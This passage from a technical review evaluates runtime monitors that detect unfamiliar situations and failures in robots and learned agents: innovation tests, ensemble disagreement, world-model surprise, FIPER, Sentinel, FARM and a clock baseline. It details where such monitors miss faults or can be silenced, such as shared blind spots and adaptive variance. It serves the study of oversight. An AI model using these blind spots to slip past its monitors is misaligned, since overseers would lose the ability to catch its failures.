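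The test also works on scores summed over time. Ten successive scores from one sensor should add up to between 3.25 and 20.48 in 95% of cases. A sum below this range is suspicious too, because the predictions fit too well. If a partly stuck sensor reduced the variance of the innovations to a quarter of its expected value, the sum would fall below 3.25 about 78% of the time. Unlike successive camera frames, the innovations of a correct filter are uncorrelated, because each prediction already uses what earlier readings imply about the next one. A learned world model could supply the predictions where no engineer can write down the equations of motion.

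None of this shows that precision weighting recognises unfamiliar images, and flows trained on photographs give some reason to doubt that it does. In a single layer of a flow, the learned scale acts like $1/\sigma$, so the Gaussian term corresponds to the weighted squared error and the volume term to the $\ln\sigma$ terms. Dropping the volume term would have removed the reversal in the ordinary Glow, but the remaining Gaussian term separated house numbers from photographs only slightly. In the Glow with a constant volume term, the weighted error was smaller for house numbers, so an alarm based on it would have treated them as more familiar than the photographs.

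Researchers have also tried the neuroscientific version on robots. *Reclaiming saliency* (2022) describes numerical experiments that adjust precision to estimate a robot's state, identify its dynamics, plan, and choose what to look at. Solving these perception and control problems doesn't show that a robot can detect situations outside its training data. The same applies to the results on brains. When a cue speeds up a button press by 20 milliseconds, people are using what they learned about its reliability over hundreds of trials, in a task where nothing is unfamiliar.

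### When the expected precision is wrong

The two-sensor example assumed that the standard deviations were known. In practice, *Bayesian theories of consciousness* notes that precisions have to be inferred from data and vary between contexts. A machine estimates them from familiar situations, so the estimates may be wrong in the unfamiliar situations a monitor is meant to detect.

Variance estimates can be wrong in either direction. If engineers measured the laser's standard deviation as 0.5 cm in clear air, and smoke raises it to 3 cm, a typical 3 cm error gets a weighted score of 36. Something has changed, so the alarm is correct, but the monitor will repeat it at almost every step until the smoke clears. If the system has instead learned that the laser is unreliable near shiny floors, with a standard deviation of 3 cm, a real obstacle that shortens the reading by 3 cm scores only 1 and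 goes unnoticed. A neural network that predicts a separate variance for each input has the same problem, because it must extrapolate the variance for an unfamiliar input, just as it does any other output.

Updating the precision while the robot runs can end false alarms after a harmless change in the weather, but it can also silence the alarm during a real fault. Suppose a fault produces errors of 3 cm from a laser that normally has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. The first errors score 36 (the squared error divided by the estimated variance). As the estimated variance rises from 0.25 towards 9, the score of each new error falls towards 1, and the alarm stops although the fault remains. Slower updating keeps the alarm on for longer in both cases. An engineer can reduce this conflict by recording the estimated variance and setting a second alarm for large changes in it.

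Perception and oversight should also treat a noisy signal differently. When a camera fogs up, a robot should rely on it less, and lowering the camera's precision is the right way to do that. But the person supervising the robot needs to know about the fog, and a monitor that shares its precisions with the control system would downweight the errors that reveal it. A monitor that takes its precisions from the current task could miss a police officer for the same reason that people counting passes miss the gorilla.

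## Does disagreement between models detect what likelihood misses?

A monitor that estimates how reliable its own signals are can be wrong in the situations it should flag. Engineers can avoid relying on a single estimate by training several models and comparing their outputs. If five models fit the training data equally well but each predict something different for a new input, the training data evidently didn't determine the answer.

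### Deep ensembles

The usual form of this idea is the deep ensemble. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed it in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a simple substitute for networks that learn a probability distribution over their weights. Several copies of one network start from different random weights, and each trains on the full training set in a different random order. Five copies is the recommended default. The ensemble's forecast is the average of its members' forecasts. Older ensembles often trained each member on a random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and resampling made the results worse in these experiments.

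Plentiful training examples push every member of the ensemble towards the same prediction. Where there are no examples, the random starting weights still influence the output, so the members can differ. Disagreement should therefore track missing data. Noise alone shouldn't produce it, because members trained on enough tosses of a fair coin will all forecast a 50–50 chance of heads.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each member's forecast from the average forecast. Dividing that sum by the number of members gives the entropy of the average forecast minus the members' average entropy, which Becktor and colleagues use for images of ships and buoys. Predictive entropy therefore has two parts that add up to the total, an aleatoric part (the members' average entropy) and an epistemic part (their disagreement). The table applies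 this split to pairs of models that forecast one of two outcomes.

| Forecasts of the two models | Predictive entropy | Aleatoric part | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 and 50–50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100–0 and 0–100 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 99–1 and 99–1, both wrong | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The bottom row shows the dangerous case, in which two models both assign 99% probability to the same wrong answer on an unfamiliar input, so neither number triggers an alarm.

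### The noisy television

Research on curiosity shows most clearly what disagreement adds to raw prediction error. Some agents explore by seeking rewards for their own prediction errors, which should be largest where the agent has seen little. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes a flaw in this method with a thought experiment. Nobody can predict the white noise on a television screen, so an agent rewarded for its errors will be drawn to it. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem emerged soon after researchers first used prediction errors as rewards in 1991.

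Suppose a pixel on the screen is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however long it trains. If several models each learn from their own sample of $n$ frames, their predictions scatter around 0.5 with a variance of $0.25/n$. Their disagreement, measured by this variance, is about 0.0025 after 100 frames and 0.000025 after 10,000.

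Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, built an agent on this principle. Five models predict the next state from the current state and the action, and the variance of their predictions is the agent's reward. The researchers also tried rewarding the variance of the models' errors, which worked much worse. If one model predicts a metre too far and another a metre too short, their errors are the same size even though their predictions are two metres apart.

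An earlier remedy compared predictions using features chosen to exclude anything the agent's actions don't affect. It failed when researchers gave the agent a remote control for the television, because the noise then depended on the agent's actions. Disagreement doesn't depend on where the noise comes from, but *URLB* (2021), a benchmark of exploration methods, adds the condition that the agent must have explored the area thoroughly. A curious agent meets this condition by continuing to learn, but engineers usually fix a monitor's models before deployment. If a robot first encounters a television after deployment, disagreement could therefore remain high for as long as the robot stays there.

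Ignoring noise also has a drawback that matters more for oversight than for exploration. If cars run the red light at a junction one time in ten, well-trained models will all forecast a 10% chance, so disagreement will be near zero when a delivery robot waits to cross, despite the risk. Disagreement can also be near zero when the models are too simple for their environment, which *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* lists as another cause of prediction error, because models with the same design can settle on the same poor approximation.

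### Uncertainty about the label and about the source

Li and colleagues object to predictive entropy, and they extend the objection to every detector built on a classifier trained only on familiar classes, whether the classifier is used alone or in an ensemble. Such a classifier can measure uncertainty about an input's label, but detection requires determining whether the input comes from a different source than the training data.

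Confusing ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones causes false alarms. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of the labelled categories, and networks trained on ImageNet are much less certain about these photographs than about others, even though they come from the same collection as the training data. When Li and colleagues tried to separate them from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from categories outside ImageNet's usual thousand, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

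It also causes missed detections. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three collections of unfamiliar images, with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass. A score based on the network's highest class probability let through 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average. Entropy and two scores computed from the network's raw outputs also missed more than 60%. In a smaller test, a network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks, with confidence that matched that for real trucks.

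The same scores did even worse on text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was right 96.3% of the time on familiar text, but at least 95% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions passed as familiar. This failure is less serious than it looks because the caption pairs call for the same three answers as the training data (the sentence follows, contradicts or does neither). The model may therefore have handled many of them correctly, in which case flagging every pair would have raised many unnecessary alarms.

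Detectors can also use a network's features, the numbers it computes just before its output. But training only requires a network to learn the features it needs to predict its labels. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

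To find the limit of such methods, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real monitor could do. On ImageNet-OOD, the classifier still had an error (one minus the AUROC) of over 5%, even with features from the largest network, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is true for a linear detector that reads one layer, but a nonlinear detector, or one that also reads other layers, might do better. Practical methods fell well short of this limit. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

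Bayesian methods and ensembles are supposed to help by isolating epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although unfamiliar inputs don't become rarer. They fitted a Bayesian output layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, until it did little better than a single fitted model with no epistemic uncertainty.

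Density models have a similar conflict between modelling familiar data well and detecting unfamiliar data. Suppose familiar readings are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar readings have mean 2 and the same variance. A perfect model of the familiar readings detects the unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.855, because it gives very low readings the same likelihood as equally extreme high ones. Moving the model's mean far below zero makes it fit the familiar readings badly, but raises the AUROC to 0.921 because likelihood now falls as readings rise. Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real features, where a Gaussian model with one cluster per ImageNet class got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD as they degraded its covariance.

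Density can also reflect distinctions that nobody cares about. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is gives a typical dog breed a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat breed, so dogs look far more unusual than cats.

Showing a classifier some unfamiliar examples during training only partly helps. One method trains it to give every label equal probability on a set of outliers. This improved detection on most datasets of new kinds of objects, but it cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects under covariate shift. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an added "unseen" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes.

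Replies so far have not refuted the main argument. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark had included a class from the training data in the set meant to be unfamiliar. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues, so the finding is mainly a warning about benchmark scores. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, reports better detection from networks that assign belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes. These networks can represent ignorance more fully, but their sets still contain only classes from the training data.

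Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining helps, since a network that has seen varied data is likely to learn more varied features. In their tests, networks were much better at detection on ImageNet-OOD when their pretraining had included the larger collection those images came from.

### Does the argument apply to predictors of the next state?

Disagreement between models detects only part of what likelihood misses. A classifier can discard anything that doesn't help it choose a label, but a model that predicts the whole next camera frame has to predict any airplane in view. But most systems predict something smaller than a whole frame. In the experiments of Pathak and colleagues, the models for video games predicted features from a random network, and those for a real robot arm predicted features from an ImageNet classifier. Models trained this way can't disagree about anything that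 the features leave out.

The other difference is that a prediction of the next state has a right answer even in an unfamiliar situation. If a classifier's only labels are "cat" and "dog", models that agree on either label for a picture of an airplane are always wrong. But a robot on an unfamiliar street still obeys the same physics, so models that agree about its motion may be right. If they are wrong, the next observation reveals the error, a correction that a deployed classifier rarely gets. Suppose three models all predict that a robot will advance one metre, but on ice it advances only 0.2 metres. Their disagreement is zero, but one step later the prediction error is 0.8 metres.

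Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that epistemic uncertainty can remain after any amount of familiar data, so the objection about growing data needs qualifying. Suppose engineers train models on many simulated buildings. The storeroom door opens when pushed in half of them and when pulled in the other half, and nothing in the corridors indicates which. A robot in a new building could explore the corridors forever without learning how the door opens, but it would find out by trying the door once.

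So epistemic uncertainty may not shrink as familiar data accumulate, but disagreement between models still can. Well-trained models all learn to forecast 50–50 for the door, so they agree. In Young's experiment on an abstract version of this problem, the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats, while the disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end. Predictive entropy would still be high, but the decomposition would attribute nearly all of it to noise.

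Young also analyses linear models with more weights than training examples, where disagreement behaves better. Suppose a model predicts a robot's movement from its speed and a slipperiness reading, and the reading was always zero in training. Training then never changes the weight on slipperiness, which keeps its random starting value in each member. The members agree on dry ground, but disagree as soon as the reading rises. In general, the disagreement at an input $x$ is

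$$\alpha^2 \lVert P x\rVert^2,$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ that lies in directions no training example covered, and $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the starting weights.

Young objects that an engineer chooses $\alpha$, so the disagreement doesn't measure how much anyone knows. Starting weights a tenth as large would cut the disagreement to a hundredth. This is a serious problem if disagreement is used to measure uncertainty, but less serious if it is used to trigger an alarm, because changing $\alpha$ multiplies the disagreement at every input by the same factor and so leaves the ranking of inputs and the AUROC unchanged.

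In real networks, the variance of an ensemble's predictions may not measure uncertainty. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies models that compute a large number of random features and learn only how to weight them. If the features are Gaussian, the ensemble's variance is proportional to that of a Gaussian process, a standard reference for uncertainty. Without that assumption, the variance measures how far a member's prediction is expected to be from that of an infinitely wide model, and it generally can't be interpreted as uncertainty. These models predict continuous quantities, so the same problem may also affect ensembles that predict the next state.

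### Several models or one larger one

Experiments on classifiers also raise doubts about what disagreement adds. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, confirmed that ensembles disagree more on shifted images than on familiar ones. But each member alone is also less certain on shifted images, so the researchers compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. If disagreement carried separate information about unfamiliarity, it should still have been higher for the shifted images. The differences were only a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

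Most of the shifted images were new or corrupted pictures of the same classes, so this is evidence about covariate shift and leaves open whether the same holds for new kinds of objects. Abe and colleagues also showed that exact Bayesian inference gives higher variance on unfamiliar data after the same adjustment. The weakness therefore seems to come from deep ensembles, which only approximate Bayesian inference.

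Disagreement may be more useful for identifying inputs that a larger model would handle better. Abe and colleagues measured, image by image, how much a four-member ensemble and a single wider network each improved on one small network. The two improvements correlated at 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. For one standard measure of forecast error, the ensemble's average gain over its members equals the variance of their predictions. Disagreement might therefore help a monitor choose which cases to hand to a stronger model, even if it is little help in telling whether an input is unfamiliar.

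Disagreement can also shrink as models get larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and measured the disagreement between the groups' average predictions. Averaging cancels individual differences, so disagreement fell sharply as the groups grew, and detection of house numbers slowly got worse. Kirsch suggests that a wide network averages over many internal parts in a similar way. Among networks trained on handwritten digits, the wider ones disagreed less but detected pictures of clothing slightly better, because the ranking of inputs survived even though the scores were smaller. An engineer who replaces a monitor's networks with larger ones should therefore reset the threshold, since disagreement might never reach the old one.

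### Shared blind spots

In an early example of models agreeing on an unfamiliar input, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and showed it letters. The members disagreed more on letters that looked unlike any digit, but agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. The members started from different random weights, but this made little difference because they had all learned from the same digits that a vertical stroke is a 1.

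Adding models to an ensemble can't remove an error that they all share. Suppose each of five models confidently gives the same wrong answer on 10% of unfamiliar inputs. If these errors were independent, all five models would make them together on only one unfamiliar input in 100,000. If the errors all come from a misleading resemblance in the training data, the five models fail together on one in ten, and so would fifty. Mixing network designs doesn't necessarily solve this. When Abe and colleagues did so, the ensembles were no more robust to shifted data than their accuracy on familiar data would predict.

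Engineers can instead train models to behave differently outside the familiar data. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) does this with an ensemble of critics, which are networks that estimate how much reward an agent will collect. In ordinary simulations, training pulls each critic's estimate towards a target computed from the observed reward. In simulations with altered physics, an extra term pushes each estimate away from its target. The critics should then agree under normal conditions and disagree under altered ones, and the method uses this disagreement to detect unfamiliar dynamics. However, the extra term doesn't push the critics away from one another, so in principle they could all move in the same direction and still agree. The alterations must also resemble the changes the agent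 will later encounter, just as the "unseen" class of cups and skyscrapers worked only for similar objects.

An agent's models can also miss an unusual situation because of what they are chosen to predict. If they predict only a robot's position and speed, they will all predict that a robot that has stopped to wait will stay where it is. That prediction would have been correct in Chandler, so neither disagreement nor prediction error would have signalled that Dot was inside a police operation.

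## How well do surprise signals work in simulated agents and robots?

Ensembles did best in early tests on reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward. In 2019 Sedlmeier and colleagues proposed UBOOD, a framework that classifies a situation as unfamiliar when the agent's epistemic uncertainty is high. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) reports that UBOOD's best version in both test environments used a bootstrap network, a close relative of the ensemble.

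Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro altered the physics of two simple control tasks and measured the spread in the agent's estimates of how good each action was. When the agent had to balance a pole four times its normal length on a cart, an ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.993. Dropout, which reruns a single network with random parts switched off, reached at most 0.780 on that task. On a pendulum task, dropout did better than the ensemble, reaching 0.727 compared with 0.619. These are the best scores from many altered versions, so typical scores were presumably lower. The benchmark also kept only the versions in which the trained agent failed, so it doesn't measure how often the detectors would flag new physics that the agent could handle.

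### Nine faults in a lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues ran a more detailed test in 2026. Their LunarLander agent can fire one of three engines or none, and it observes eight numbers at each step: the craft's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps, then tested them on 20 flights for each of nine faults, with every fault starting at step 166. The table gives averages over the nine faults, and the longest possible delay is 334 steps.

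| Detector | What raises its score | Mean AUROC | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | A next state far from every prediction | 0.874 | 272 |
| Window statistics | Unusual averages, trends or variation over recent steps | 0.839 | 49 |
| Kernel density | A state in a region with few normal examples | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread among predictions of the next state | 0.720 | 132 |
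| Autoencoder | Poor reconstruction after compression | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average normal state | 0.649 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Rapid separation from similar normal flights | 0.539 | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | Small deviations that add up | 0.495 | 146 |

The prediction-error detector also uses an ensemble, but it waits for the outcome. Each of $M$ networks forecasts a distribution for the next state, the detector draws $K$ samples from each, and the score is the squared distance from the real next state to the closest sample:

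$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\left\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\right\rVert^2.$$

Taking the closest sample makes the score tolerant of noise that the networks predict. The score can also reveal errors that the networks share, such as when they all predict that a robot on ice will move forward a metre. It reveals these errors only one step after the action.

No detector was best on every fault. The next table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault, and the share of normal steps it would flag at a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps.

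| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the sensors | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% |
| Some sensors' readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% |
| All readings shifted and more variable | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% |
| Delayed observations | Prediction error | 0.697 | 85% |
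| Engine control stuck on one action | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% |
| All movements exaggerated | Prediction error | 0.927 | 17% |
| Movements exaggerated gradually | Prediction error | 0.869 | 49% |
| Movements exaggerated only with the main engine | Prediction error | 0.636 | 88% |

Delayed observations are hard to detect because each reading is normal on its own. The lag is constant, so two successive readings also form a real step from a normal flight. Only the recorded action doesn't match the readings. With a lag of eight steps, the push from an engine appears in the record eight steps after the agent fired it, beside whatever action the agent has chosen by then. If the agent repeats one action for a long time, this mismatch disappears too.

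The researchers added the delay and the four sensor faults at the top of the table to recordings of finished flights, so the agent never had to steer with late or faulty data. A real delay would probably make it overcorrect, and the resulting motion might be easier to detect. The near-perfect scores on the sensor faults show that detectors can recognise corrupted data, but none of these faults affected whether a flight succeeded.

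The score for the main-engine fault may be low partly because the benchmark labels every step after the fault starts as faulty, although the fault acts only when the agent commands the main engine. If the agent did so on 27% of steps, a detector that was perfect on those steps and no better than chance on the rest would score about 0.64. Even so, the prediction-error alarm did not go off in any of the 20 flights with this fault.

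Detection also depends on the size of the fault. Prediction error had an AUROC of 0.608 when movements were 15% larger than normal and 0.927 when they were 2.2 times as large as normal.

### Scores that rise with time

These AUROCs compare each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a clean flight. Comparing steps before and after the fault in one flight is simpler but misleading, because it makes the Lyapunov detector look almost as good as prediction error (0.901 versus 0.935). With the same-step comparison, the Lyapunov detector falls to 0.539 and prediction error to 0.874.

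Mittag and colleagues measured how much the scores drift without any fault by labelling every step after 166 in clean flights as faulty. The Lyapunov detector separated the earlier steps from the later ones with an AUROC of 0.812, and five of the other detectors scored between 0.63 and 0.68. A detector that used only the step number as its score would get 1.0 on this before-and-after comparison, but 0.5 when faulty and clean flights are compared at the same step.

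A high AUROC still doesn't guarantee a timely alarm. The threshold for prediction error was the highest score on a held-out set of normal steps, so one odd step was enough to set it very high. When all movements were exaggerated, prediction error took 297 steps on average to raise an alarm, while window statistics took 27, even though prediction error had the higher AUROC (0.927 against 0.899). A lower threshold would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms.

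All of these results come from one game and one trained agent, with eight tidy numbers as input.

### World models that watch through a camera

For an agent with a camera, a world model can supply the prediction. A monitor built on one goes through four operations at every step:

1. It predicts. From a memory $h_t$ of past images and actions, the model forms a distribution $p(z_t \mid h_t)$ over $z_t$, a compressed description of the next image.
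2. It observes. The image $x_t$ arrives, and the model forms a new distribution $p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$.
3. It scores the difference, usually with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\bigr)$. This is Bayesian surprise applied to the model's belief about the current state.
4. It acts on the score, for example by stopping the agent or calling an operator.

The third operation normally needs a threshold, and choosing one takes some idea of how large the anomalies will be. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, replace it with a comparison inside the model. They compare the full estimate, made from memory and image together, with estimates made from the memory alone, the image alone, and neither. There is no alarm as long as

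$$D_{\text{memory}} \le D_{\text{neither}} - D_{\text{image}},$$

where each $D$ is the divergence of the full estimate from the partial one. Suppose the three values on a normal step are 2, 12 and 3 nats. Since 2 is less than 9, nothing happens. If lava appears where the model expected floor, they might become 15, 14 and 6. Now 15 exceeds 8, and the alarm goes off.

In unchanged environments, the rule raised false alarms at most 1% of the time, while an ensemble-based detector raised them 17% to 43% of the time on the study's Atari video games. The study tested 12 changes to those games, such as making the cars on a road invisible, and the rule's underlying score had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on eight of them. Changes to how things move were harder to detect. When the researchers altered the damping of a simulated four-legged robot, the AUROC was about 0.51 and the average detection delay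 was 90 steps or more.

In the same study, an agent learned to walk through a door from left to right, so it almost never saw the back of the door. When it started on the other side, the monitor flagged the back of the door as novel, though it was harmless. The researchers had meant the monitor to detect a goal that no longer worked, and its accuracy at this was 0.49. After they trained the agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 0.91. A world model's surprise signal depends on where its agent went during training, and an agent visits fewer places as it gets better at a task.

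An agent can also respond to surprise without calling for help. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) reports that novelty detection benefits algorithms that use a world model to plan. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use surprise to decide which sensors a simulated car should ignore. In the driving simulator CARLA, they corrupted up to five of the car's sensors with noise, glare, flicker or delay. Their method searches for the set of sensors that gives the lowest surprise, and the car then drives using only those. They had trained the car with random sensors missing so that a missing sensor would not itself cause surprise.

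On the three driving tasks (a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road), this car kept most of its reward as sensors failed, while the rewards of an ordinary world-model agent often fell to near zero or below. A second version, for a car with one camera, discards any frame whose reconstruction error is five standard deviations above normal and drives on the model's prediction until a frame passes this check.

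The study reports reward, not how often the method identified the right sensor, and in the tests with several sensors at least one always worked. A more serious limitation is that the surprises were all meaningless corruption, which a car should ignore. If a child ran into the road in view of only one camera, that camera's image would also differ from the prediction, and a rule that keeps the least surprising sensors could discard it. This is a practical form of the dark-room problem, and a reason to report a rejected sensor to someone even when the car can drive without it.

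### Robots that learned from demonstrations

Many current robot arms learn by imitating human demonstrations. Their policies (the models that choose actions) generate short sequences of planned movements, using methods similar to those of image generators. These policies can handle some unfamiliar scenes, so an alarm triggered by unfamiliarity alone would interrupt them too often.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a system that raises an alarm only if both the recent observations are unfamiliar and the planned actions are uncertain.

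To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER takes a network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to copy its outputs on scenes from successful runs. The copy is accurate on similar scenes and tends to be wrong on others, so the copying error is the score. FIPER also samples many action plans from the policy and computes their entropy. Variance would be misleading because it can be high when a robot simply has two good options. Suppose the possible hand positions fall into eight bins. If half the plans pass an obstacle far to the left and half far to the right, the variance is large but the entropy is only 1 bit. Plans scattered evenly over all eight bins have 3 bits, which suggests that the policy is uncertain what to do. FIPER sums both scores over a short window, so a single odd frame has less effect.

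FIPER sets its thresholds using only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Across three simulated and two real tasks, it flagged 91% of failed runs and 35% of successful ones. If one run in ten fails, 1,000 runs would produce 91 correct alarms and 315 false ones, so about 22% of alarms would be correct.

Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms in successful runs under familiar conditions, but only for two of the three kinds of threshold they tried. The 91% figure comes from the third kind. With one of the kinds covered by the proof, FIPER caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successes. Requiring both signs is clearly better than accepting either. With the thresholds behind the 91% figure, accepting either sign flagged every failure but also 95% of successes.

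*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, an earlier system that combines a different measure of the robot's plans with a check on its progress. A robot usually carries out part of a plan and then makes a new one, so successive plans overlap in time. Sentinel's first monitor, STAC, measures how much the overlapping parts differ. The score is high when the robot's plans keep changing, but not when the robot consistently does the wrong thing, so a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images) separately checks whether the task is advancing.

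STAC adds up its scores over the whole run. Römer and colleagues found that this improved accuracy but delayed detection, and concluded that the running total identified failed runs mainly because those runs were longer.

*FARM* (2026) moves further from surprise. Pei, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FARM*, take a large pretrained world model, leave it unchanged, and train a small network of 33,985 parameters to read its internal states. That network learns from runs labelled as successes or failures, so it can pick up signs of failure that have nothing to do with novelty. On new runs of the seven training tasks, the AUROC was 0.857. A separate comparison included three tasks that the readout had never seen:

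| Method | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FARM | 0.837 | 0.657 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.772 | 0.611 |
| Error in copying a random network | 0.668 | 0.580 |
| Flow-based likelihood score | 0.656 | 0.522 |
| STAC with one plan per step | 0.583 | 0.683 |

Labels helped a lot on familiar tasks but much less on new ones, where a simple check of the robot's consistency did slightly better. The distance, copying and likelihood scores in this table also used examples of failure, since each compared closeness to past successes with closeness to past failures. They would probably have done worse without them.

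With 35 labelled runs of each new task, FARM's score rose to 0.758. On real robots without retraining, the results ranged from near chance to good, depending on the robot and the training runs. For two of the three kinds of robot, the score came from the end of each recording, so those results don't measure early warning.

### A clock that beats the monitors

A robot run usually stops when the robot succeeds, while a failing robot keeps trying until it reaches a time limit. A monitor that can raise an alarm at any step therefore has more chances to do so in a failed run, and one that uses only the elapsed time can do very well. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested such a monitor in *EgoOddball* by replacing FIPER's two warning signs with a clock and keeping FIPER's calibration and scoring. The clock's score is the number of steps so far, and it raises an alarm when a run has lasted longer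 than most successful runs did.

The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that are flagged and the share of successful runs that are not flagged. Random guessing scores 0.5. Time-weighted accuracy is similar but gives less credit for late alarms. Flagging a failure after 30% of the maximum time gets 70% of the credit, and flagging it at the last step gets none.

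| Task | FIPER, balanced | Clock, balanced | FIPER, time-weighted | Clock, time-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

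The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. On PushT, every failed run reached the 38-step limit. Both monitors flagged nearly all of the failed runs, but the clock raised no alarm on 94% of the successful runs, compared with 44% for FIPER.

Run lengths alone determine how well any such clock could do. An alarm at a fixed step $\tau$ flags exactly the runs that last longer than $\tau$. If $F_S(\tau)$ and $F_F(\tau)$ are the shares of successful and failed runs that have ended by then, the balanced accuracy is

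$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[F_S(\tau) + 1 - F_F(\tau)\bigr].$$

If 90% of successes but only 10% of failures have ended by step 30, a clock that flags every run still going after that step scores 0.9. Li, Fan and colleagues calculated the best score such a clock could get on 25 published sets of robot runs, and it was at least 0.76 on 21 of them. For stacking blocks, the best possible score was 0.99, but the clock in the table scored 0.500 because calibrating it on successful runs set the alarm too late.

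In Sentinel's tests on a real robot pushing a chair, versions of STAC did no better than elapsed time alone at detecting failures. Over ten successful and ten failed runs, elapsed time had a balanced accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for STAC. The vision-language model GPT-4o had 0.95, but with 20 runs its lead over elapsed time could easily be chance.

To confirm the cause, the researchers ran a robot policy for 816 new simulated episodes and scored them under two rules. The clock scored 0.500 when every episode lasted equally long and 0.965 when episodes ended at success.

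Elapsed time is still a reasonable signal. A robot that has been pushing a block for longer than it ever needed before probably needs help, and a timer is an easy way to detect this. But the timer goes off late, and a camera-based monitor is worth building only if it improves on the timer.

### What is left after the audit

Time-weighted accuracy was fairly robust to the clock, though not completely. The clock never significantly beat FIPER on this metric, and it did clearly worse on stacking and folding. But a clock set with hindsight to the best possible step would have reached 0.646 on stacking and 0.570 on PushT, both above FIPER. FIPER's figures are also slightly inflated, because its developers chose the window length and the type of threshold using the test runs. When Li, Fan and colleagues chose them on separate runs, time-weighted accuracy fell by 0.04 on average.

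A stricter test compares only runs still going at a given step, so elapsed time can't help a monitor, as with the matched times for the lunar lander. A quarter of the way through, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 0.547 on sorting and 0.601 on stacking, both better than chance. On PushT it was no better than chance at any point tested. STAC scored between 0.49 and 0.63 on its PushT runs a quarter of the way through. These monitors provide some information beyond elapsed time, but much less than their headline scores suggest.

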